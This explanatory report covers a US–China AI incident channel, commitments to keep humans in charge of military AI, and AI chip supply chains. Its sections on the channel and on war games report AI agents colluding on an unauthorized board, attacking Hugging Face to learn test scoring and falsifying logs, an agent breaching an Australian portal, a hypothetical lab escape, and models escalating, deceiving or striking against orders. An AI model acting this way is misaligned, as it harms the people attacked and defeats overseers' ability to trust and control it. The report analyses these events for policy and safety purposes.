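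On November 24 the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th or what, if anything, they settled. Gilad Abiri's accompanying article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to the work on testing standards.

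### What the channel would carry

Two cases from 2026 suggest what kind of event would lead to a warning. The larger is the attack on Hugging Face, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

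This would have looked very much like a state operation to the network's owner, because hundreds of attackers coordinated with each other and some covered their tracks. Few intelligence officers would guess, or easily believe, that the actual motive was to better understand a test score.

OpenAI was also slow to discover that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the target had been Chinese, the US government could not have sent an accurate warning for the first nine days, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible.

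In the second case, which crossed a border, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government one. As an American ally, Australia has many other ways to ask Washington what happened, while China has fewer and its officials would have more reason to doubt the answer.

### Following one alert

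Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory's test environment and disables the computer network of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patient records within minutes, and local officials report the attack to Beijing. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to rented servers in the United States within a day, and they would then know more about it than anyone in Washington.

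The laboratory must first notice that its agent is responsible and tell the US government. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The September announcements do not cover this step, leaving open which companies must report, to whom and how soon. A company would have reasons to wait, since an early report could be wrong and could help anyone who wanted to sue.

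An American official must then decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. This threshold is also undefined, and the experts expect different ones. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu case meets both tests, while the Australian breach clearly meets only Triolo's.

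If American agents entered Chinese systems 100 times a year and did serious harm in two of those cases, Triolo's trigger would produce about two warnings a week and Chan's would produce two a year. Frequent warnings would keep the staff in practice and show them what an ordinary accident looks like. But each warning would also reveal to a rival a security failure at an American company, so Washington would probably prefer Chan's higher threshold. Under that threshold, though, officials would seldom use the line and might handle it badly in an emergency.

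The official must also decide what kind of event it is. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case might look like an accident until someone discovers that a criminal had stolen a password and instructed the agent. It is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing in that case.

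Next, someone has to send the warning. Triolo expects both governments to need dedicated technical staff, either in their existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither has publicly named an office for this. Treasury officials and a Chinese vice premier handled the talks together with trade, but they could not explain how an agent got through a hospital's firewall. The armed forces have their own arrangements. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that American and Chinese defense officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. If the agent belonged to a military contractor, officials would need to know in advance which of the two lines to use.

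A useful warning would identify the agent, give the time it escaped, list the systems it had entered and explain how to block it. The two governments have not publicly agreed on a format for such warnings or said how senior an official should receive them. Sisson thinks a warning should quickly reach both leaders if the incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident affecting one hospital would probably not qualify, though one affecting ten might.

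Someone in Beijing with the authority to act has to receive the message, which is far from certain given how often Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered. Technicians would then compare the American account with the hospital's records. From those records, they could confirm that the attack came from the addresses in the message and stopped when the laboratory shut the agent down, but not that nobody had ordered it. No one has yet defined what evidence they could request from the laboratory.

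Finally, Beijing has to reply. It might ask for technical help, demand compensation, or wait. EconoTimes points out that the public statements do not explain what should follow an alert. An agreed first reply would be valuable even if it contained only a confirmation of receipt and a promise to consult before taking countermeasures. Without one, American officials might interpret silence as preparation for retaliation.

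### Why a bare message may not reassure

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers the channel a step in the right direction but sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that it is not attacking deliberately. The Straits Times quotes his example of AI agents that gain access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

The calculation is the same as for the neighbor that announces a military exercise, but a message is easier to fake. Suppose Chinese officials again start from a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate, and expect Washington to call it an accident in 90% of real accidents and 50% of deliberate attacks. In 100 cases, Washington would send this message after 63 of the 70 accidents and 15 of the 30 deliberate attacks. A message therefore lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate to 15 in 78, or about 19%.

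If a deliberate attacker would always send the message, the 30 attacks produce 30 messages, and the chance that a given message follows an attack is 30 in 93, or about 32%. Receiving the message then slightly raises suspicion, because some honest accidents go unreported.

The second case seems closer to what a suspicious official would assume, since a government that has damaged a hospital may gain time by blaming a malfunction.

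A fast message could make things worse as long as laboratories are slow to notice their own accidents. Suppose there are 70 real accidents and 30 deliberate attacks. If companies discover only 10% of the accidents within a day, while half of the attackers falsely claim an accident in that time, the first day brings 7 honest messages and 15 false ones. About 68% of these early messages come from attackers. The figures are invented, but they show that prompt warnings can reassure only if companies report accidents quickly enough for honest governments to usually send such warnings.

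Messages would help more if they included evidence an attacker would be reluctant to share. Washington might attach detailed records of the agent's instructions and actions in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Of the messages with records, 56 would then come from accidents and 3 from attacks, so the chance of an attack would fall to about 5%. But the Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so records that the agent could have altered would not be enough. Records from a cloud provider or another outside company would be more convincing, although a Chinese official might still doubt an American provider.

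The message can also be useful to people who don't believe it. The hospital's technicians could use the description to remove the agent, whatever its purpose, and doctors who get their patient records back are less likely to lose patients. Fewer deaths would mean less pressure on Chinese leaders to retaliate. This benefit requires only that the technical details be correct, which the technicians can check themselves.

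### Whether the channel would last

Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. A warning about the Chengdu agent would reveal a weakness in an American laboratory's controls, and perhaps a software flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. China's reply would show how quickly it detects intrusions. If either government used what it learned to attack the other, the warnings would probably soon become vague or stop.

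Politics could end them sooner. Beijing suspended a military hotline in 2022, and although the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, UA.News reports that they have made only limited use of it since. The AI channel grew out of trade talks, which may protect it when military relations break down, since both countries have strong reasons to keep negotiating over trade. But that connection also exposes it to trade disputes. Bessent's department helped write new limits on Chinese access to American AI chips that took effect around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The subject of chips also diverted the Geneva talks in 2024.

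Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve discussions. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough that narrowed the lead could make Washington less willing to talk just as warnings became more important.

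Sisson did not expect a major breakthrough in November, but she thought that even a modest agreement could provide a basis for later cooperation. The experts who spoke to VOA would have counted an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices as a success. The Hugging Face case would suit such an exchange. Both sides could work through the published reports, decide when a warning should have gone out, and identify where their procedures differ before either has to send the other a real warning.

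## Commitments to keep humans in charge of military AI

Governments have promised to keep a person in charge when their armed forces use AI, so that a machine does not start a war by itself. None of these promises is legally binding, and they differ in which decisions a person has to control.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to review AI weapons under the laws of war, test them throughout their service life, and train operators to understand their limits. They should also be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, but China and Russia had not. The first version called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use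 nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence before other states endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how the major powers withdrew their support. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, but neither the United States nor China endorsed its "Pathways to Action".

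Only about a third of the countries at the A Coruña summit agreed to the text there. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since listed 45 endorsements, including those of nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan.

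The Seoul text included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Before the third summit, an expert commission went further and recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use. The A Coruña text omits the subject. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals.

### Votes at the United Nations

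The UN General Assembly has voted on resolutions about military AI in general, AI in nuclear command, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These resolutions do not bind member states. The 2025 figures below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2024 figures come from an earlier United Nations summary and Human Rights Watch (2024).

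| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstained | Major powers that did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | 165 | 2 | 6 | Russia against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia and the United States against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Russia and the United States against; China abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against; China abstained |
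| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States against; China abstained |

The United States had supported the general resolution in 2024. The main practical step in the 2025 version was a few days of informal talks in Geneva, but the American delegation said it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over AI, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that the resolution passed again in 2026. The resolution on autonomous weapons also passed again, with 163 votes in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

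The UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), divided countries most. It demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained (RSIS, 2026). The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control over nuclear use, and the resolution acknowledges those promises. These three states may object less to the principle than to letting other countries judge how they apply it.

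Russia voted against all five resolutions in the table. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, has said that Russia sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news. He also said that new technologies should not replace people's critical assessment of results, the Russian television channel 5-tv reports. Russia therefore accepts that people should exercise judgment but opposes new rules that would require it. Its own UN resolution on AI, which a committee approved in November 2026, explicitly excludes military use, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Russia is using increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine, so new limits would affect it during a war.

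Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to work toward an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had forced diplomats to cancel several meetings that week. The members did not decide whether anything they adopt in 2028 will be legally binding.

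### From Lima to Shenzhen

In the best-known promise between the United States and China, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording would let an AI model study radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The Los Angeles Times describes the promise more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

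The Lima statement was short and created no legal duty, but both governments endorsed the same published sentence. The understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 is less certain. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and the public knows of it mainly because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the next day.

Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an AI-controlled patrol boat fired on a foreign drone with no human involved, it would violate the first version but probably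 not the second, because a single burst of gunfire is unlikely to count as a major operation.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not single out weapons. Mint cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

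### What human control can mean, from sensing to launch

A military decision has several stages, and a person could control some while a machine controls the others. The table shows these stages for a warning of a missile attack.

| Stage | What a machine might do | What real human control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sort radar and satellite signals and raise an alarm | Someone can examine the signals as well as the alarm |
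| Assessment | Estimate whether the attack is real and who launched it | An analyst checks the estimate against a source the machine did not use |
| Advice | List and rank possible responses | The leader also sees the options the machine ranked low, including waiting |
| Decision | Recommend one response | A person with authority chooses and has time to refuse |
| Launch | Send the order and guide the weapons | Crews confirm that the order is genuine, and someone can cancel it for as long as possible |

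The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France promise more broadly to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That would include much of the assessment before a decision and the launch after it. The General Assembly's resolution covers the whole command system.

These differences could decide whether a false alarm leads to war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a malfunction. Petrov assessed warnings and had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace someone in his role with an AI model and still keep the Lima promise.

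Military planners also distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. Warships often need the second arrangement against incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Bessent's word "involved" could cover either arrangement, and might even cover an officer who switches on an autonomous system and then doesn't monitor it.

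### How approval can become a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence or one's own judgment. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defense missiles in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both planes as missiles. People were in charge of the batteries, but they had little time to decide and had learned to trust the software.

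In an invented example, an AI system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target might catch 40 of the mistakes, leaving 10 wrongful strikes. With only 20 seconds per target, they might catch 5, leaving 45. In both cases a person has approved every strike, so the government could truthfully say that it kept its promise.

Trusting the machine can also be reasonable, especially in a crisis. A warning system might never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In peacetime, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100,000, so about 99% of alarms would be false, and an officer would have good reason to wait. During a severe crisis, the chance might rise to 1 in 100, and about 91% of alarms would be real. Few officers would dismiss an alarm then, so a false one is most dangerous when relations are already bad.

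Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations if there are no clear rules on which decisions people must make.

AI could also give people more time to think. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If software shortened the assessment of a warning from eight minutes to three, a president could have five more minutes to decide. But this helps only if commanders give the time to the president instead of using it to launch sooner.

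### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they play national leaders. In each game, one model controlled all eight simulated countries and chose their actions from a list of 27 over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described their consequences. Some games began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

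According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five models initially escalated by a statistically significant amount, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the public version's safety training, which suggests that such training matters.

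*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers depended on details of the instructions. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the members agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. A model that simulates a staff meeting may therefore give a commander little idea of how real advisers would disagree.

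The models behind these early results are now obsolete, but tests of later ones have not been reassuring. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Fujimoto and Benz report that the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

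In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model could signal one intention and do something else, and its options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or made a lasting concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This matters for human control because commanders are most likely to depend on a model's advice when time is short.

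### What a simulated game can show

These results do not mean that real AI systems would start a nuclear war in 95% of crises, because the researchers chose the scenarios and listed nuclear strikes among the options. A model may also respond as if the exercise were fiction, and its training data include many stories and strategy books in which crises escalate. Like human players, it faces no real losses in a simulated war.

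Real command also involves lawyers, allies and officers who can object, and no government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. A more realistic worry is that a model will advise the people who have that authority. The four experiments do not measure the effect of such advice because the models played either alone or separately from the human teams. A better test would give some officers a model's advice, including some bad advice, and compare their decisions with those of officers who received no advice.

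Games are more useful for finding what changes a model's behavior. If a model becomes more aggressive when researchers add a deadline, an army knows one condition to test before using the model. Games can also reveal rare failures. If a model recommends an unjustified strike once in every 200 consultations, a staff that consults it 20 times a day can expect one such recommendation in a ten-day crisis, even though the model might have looked safe in a short trial.

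Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Governments could begin to fill this gap by repeating the experiments with their own officers and procedures, although they would probably keep the results secret.

### Do promises help if nobody can check them?

A rival cannot see whether an officer studied an AI system's advice or approved it unread. Methods for verifying compliance are at an early stage, so for now these commitments depend on each government's interest in keeping them.

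That interest is often strong, because few leaders want a machine to take away their most important decision. A public promise can also affect what armed forces buy and teach. If a defense ministry turns the Lima sentence into an order, a program manager can reject warning software that hides its raw data, and instructors can train officers to question the software. The principle appeals to other nuclear powers, including India. India did not support the 2025 nuclear resolution, but in October 2026 its delegate told the UN that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

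Promises might also help an officer refuse an order. Suppose a general orders a colonel to let an AI model fire missiles without approval. If the army's regulations require a person to approve each launch, the colonel can point to the rule and ask for the order in writing. An unwritten diplomatic understanding gives the colonel almost nothing to cite. For this purpose, Lima is more useful than Shenzhen, and a national regulation is more useful than either.

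Critics of unverifiable promises can cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, while the United States had already given up its own. A false promise about human control would probably do less damage, because neither Washington nor Beijing has given up a weapon in return. The main risk is that either government could be misled about how the other would behave in a crisis.

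The promise is also least reliable when a government fears a first strike on its leaders, which is when the promise matters most. That government may want a machine like the Soviet "dead hand" to retaliate in their place, whatever it promised in peacetime.

The promise could also make an accident look deliberate. Suppose an American AI system sinks a Chinese ship without orders. If Chinese officials believe that a person approves every major American attack, they will conclude that someone in Washington or the fleet chose to sink it. If the United States explained that the machine had acted alone, it would be admitting that it had broken its promise. The two governments could reduce this danger by writing down the Shenzhen understanding and listing which systems can fire without approval, such as a ship's missile defenses. Each side would then know which systems could still cause an accident.

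## Where AI chips come from and how production is being spread

Progress on diversifying chip production is easier to check than promises about military AI. A rival can photograph a chip factory from space, but it cannot see whether an officer questions a machine's advice. However, the number of factories elsewhere does not show how many AI chips the world could make without Taiwan, because those factories may rely on suppliers or plants there for the production step before or after their own.

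### From design software to server

To design an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD describe what it should do, then use specialized software to arrange tens of billions of switches, called transistors, and check the layout for errors. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC is by far the largest foundry.

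The foundry prints the layout on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimeters across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or fill it with metal. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes about three months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Each costs around $200 million or more, and ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. Companies name each generation of the process in nanometers, though the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip. A 2-nanometer process is newer than a 4-nanometer one and packs transistors more tightly.

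An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and several of these stacks on a base with very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging, which seals a chip and connects it to a circuit board, is done in many countries, including China, Malaysia and Mexico, but few plants can do the advanced kind. When TSMC made its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Other companies, most of them Taiwanese, then build the packaged chips into servers with power supplies, cooling and network connections.

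| Step | Leading firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | About three-quarters of world sales in 2024 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | About 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all supply; SK Hynix alone had about 60% in mid-2025 |
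| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | Mostly in Taiwan; companies publish few comparable figures |
| AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | Taiwanese firms build about 90%, many of them in Mexico and the US |

The 90% figure for processors comes from the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) and refers to chips physically made in Taiwan. UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п'яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, which relays a CNBC report, gives a similar figure for TSMC's share of world production. Opening a TSMC plant in Arizona lowers Taiwan's share but not TSMC's. UA.News adds that TSMC still makes nearly all of its 2-nanometer chips, its most advanced, in Taiwan.

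The supply chain also depends on raw materials. Wafers start as quartz, and chipmakers use copper and tungsten for wiring, gallium and germanium for specialized chips, and helium to cool wafers and keep out unwanted gases. Motors in the factory machines contain rare-earth magnets. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%. Chinese companies also supply most gallium and germanium, and Stimson notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Japanese companies lead in ultra-pure chemicals, and Japan's Ajinomoto, a food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the packages of high-end processors.

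Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65% of the world market. Taiwan is the best known of these chokepoints.

### What would survive without Taiwan

If a war or blockade cut off everything made in Taiwan, the supply of AI chips would depend on both wafer factories (fabs) and packaging plants elsewhere. Assume, for illustration, that those fabs make 30% of the world's AI processor wafers, but the packaging plants can handle only 10% of its AI chips. At most 10% of finished output would remain, and two-thirds of the remaining wafers could not be packaged. Building new fabs could raise the 30% to 50%, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, without increasing finished output, while doubling packaging capacity would double it.

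In general, surviving output cannot exceed the smallest surviving share at any essential step. The 30% in the example is close to TSMC's 2025 forecast that Arizona would have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips once the six fabs then planned there were finished.

Even the 10% figure is an upper limit. A packaging plant equipped for one company's chips cannot quickly switch to another's. Moving a processor design from TSMC to Samsung usually takes more than a year because engineers have to redo much of the layout. Stocks of finished chips would help for some months, but buyers rarely keep many because AI chips soon become outdated.

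Spreading a supply chain over more countries can also make it more fragile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five countries each perform one essential step, and each independently has a 2% chance of a serious disruption in a given year. The chance that at least one of them stops the whole chain is about 10%. If each step had a second country able to perform it for everyone, the chance of losing any given step that year would fall from 2% to 0.04%.

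Stimson reports that Qatar produced 34% of the world's helium until the war in Iran forced it to stop, which left chipmakers thousands of kilometers away short of helium in 2026. Building new fabs in places such as Arizona or Japan doesn't remove this risk, because they need helium too.

### TSMC in Arizona

The largest effort to move advanced chipmaking out of Taiwan is TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC announced it in 2020 as a single $12 billion plant, then raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* lists ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center in the current plan. The US government has supported the project with up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

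On December 4, 2026, when President Trump attended a groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth of the ten fabs, one was producing chips in volume. The table combines dates from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* with the schedule in Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (July 2026).

| Fab | Process | Progress | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
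| First | 4-nanometer | Volume production since late 2024 | None announced |
| Second | 3-nanometer | Building finished; TSMC is installing machines | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometer and the generation after it | Construction began in 2025 | Machines arrive in September 2027; volume production by 2030 |
| Fourth | Not stated | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 | Not stated |
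| Fifth | Not stated | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | Not stated |

The first fab is a success. At the ceremony, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company had already shipped millions of server processors made there, and Tim Cook of Apple expected the site to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. Trading Center warns against adding these figures together, because they cover different products and periods. They are also a poor measure of AI capacity, because a wafer holds roughly 600 phone processors but only about 60 of the largest AI processors, before subtracting defective ones.

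In 2022 TSMC said that its first two Arizona fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year. The company's total capacity in 2024 was about 17 million wafers a year, so the two fabs would add about 3.5%. That total includes capacity for many older chips, so Arizona's share of advanced capacity will be larger.

Other companies are adding American capacity. Intel began making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025. Samsung has built a plant in Taylor, Texas, and Tesla has agreed to buy $16.5 billion worth of AI chips from it. Amkor plans to start advanced packaging in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana at about the same time. These two packaging projects are much smaller than TSMC's, but they could add more to surviving output than another fab would if packaging is the scarcest step. TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas.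 Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* reports that TSMC's decision depends partly on a property tax reduction.

The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". The two percentages measure different things. If American companies bought 60% of the world's advanced chips, meeting 40% of their demand at home would take 24% of world output. Even that looks unachievable by early 2029, because the second Arizona fab is due to start volume production only in late 2027 and the third by 2030.

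### The trade terms between Washington and Taipei

The United States has also used tariffs to encourage Taiwanese companies to make chips on American soil. It signed an investment memorandum with Taiwan in January 2026 and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade the next month. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a fact sheet on the January deal, lists at least $250 billion in new direct investment by Taiwanese companies and at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees from Taiwan. In return, the United States caps its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

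The deal also sets duty-free quotas for chips. A Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special duties that Washington intends to place on semiconductors. Once the plant is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

Suppose a company builds a plant that can make 100,000 chips a year. It may import 250,000 chips duty-free each year during construction and 150,000 afterward. Once the plant is running, the company can still supply American customers with 250,000 chips a year duty-free, but 40% of them are now made domestically, which matches the administration's target, intentionally or not. The rule gives companies a reason to build, but how much the exemption is worth depends on how high the duties are. Washington had not announced them by November 26, according to The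 Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

Much of the promised investment is also uncertain. Asked whether the Texas fab counts toward the $250 billion total, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that companies plan the investments themselves and the economics ministry only adds up their projects, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君:非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. It is unclear how much of TSMC's $265 billion is included in that total, so adding the two sums could count some investment twice.

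UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅* reports that the government's first installment of financing is $800 million and that officials will not rush into a second. That is 0.3% of the promised $250 billion, although a guarantee fund can support loans larger than itself. In December 2026 the two governments were still negotiating which suppliers of tools and materials would share the tariff exemption, and the trade agreement had not yet gone to Taiwan's legislature.

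### Japan, Europe, South Korea and India

Japan has two main projects. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto started volume production in December 2024 with 12- to 28-nanometer processes, which suit cars and cameras but not leading AI processors. TSMC said in February 2026 that it planned to make 3-nanometer chips at a second fab there. Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports with more than $11 billion, is trying to start directly with 2-nanometer chips. It made working transistors on a trial line in Hokkaido in July 2025, but to reach its goal of volume production in 2027, it also has to make most of the chips on each wafer usable.

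The European Union passed its Chips Act in 2023 to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. In 2024 the European Commission forecast a share of only 11.7%. Elcano puts total investment at barely €80 billion and blames the weak results partly on governments competing to attract factories. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel canceled the project. TSMC and three European partners are building a €10 billion fab in Dresden, with the German government providing half the money. It will open around the end of 2027 but will use older 12- to 28-nanometer processes.

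ASML is Europe's greatest strength in the chip industry, but it does not give Europe a secure supply of chips. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells its EUV machines almost entirely to customers in the United States and East Asia. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a proposal for a second Chips Act. At a Paris summit that December, ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens presented plans for a large chip design center. IO+ says the companies are "exploring" the idea, while Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports a commitment to build several centers. Either way, European designs would still need a foundry, probably in Asia.

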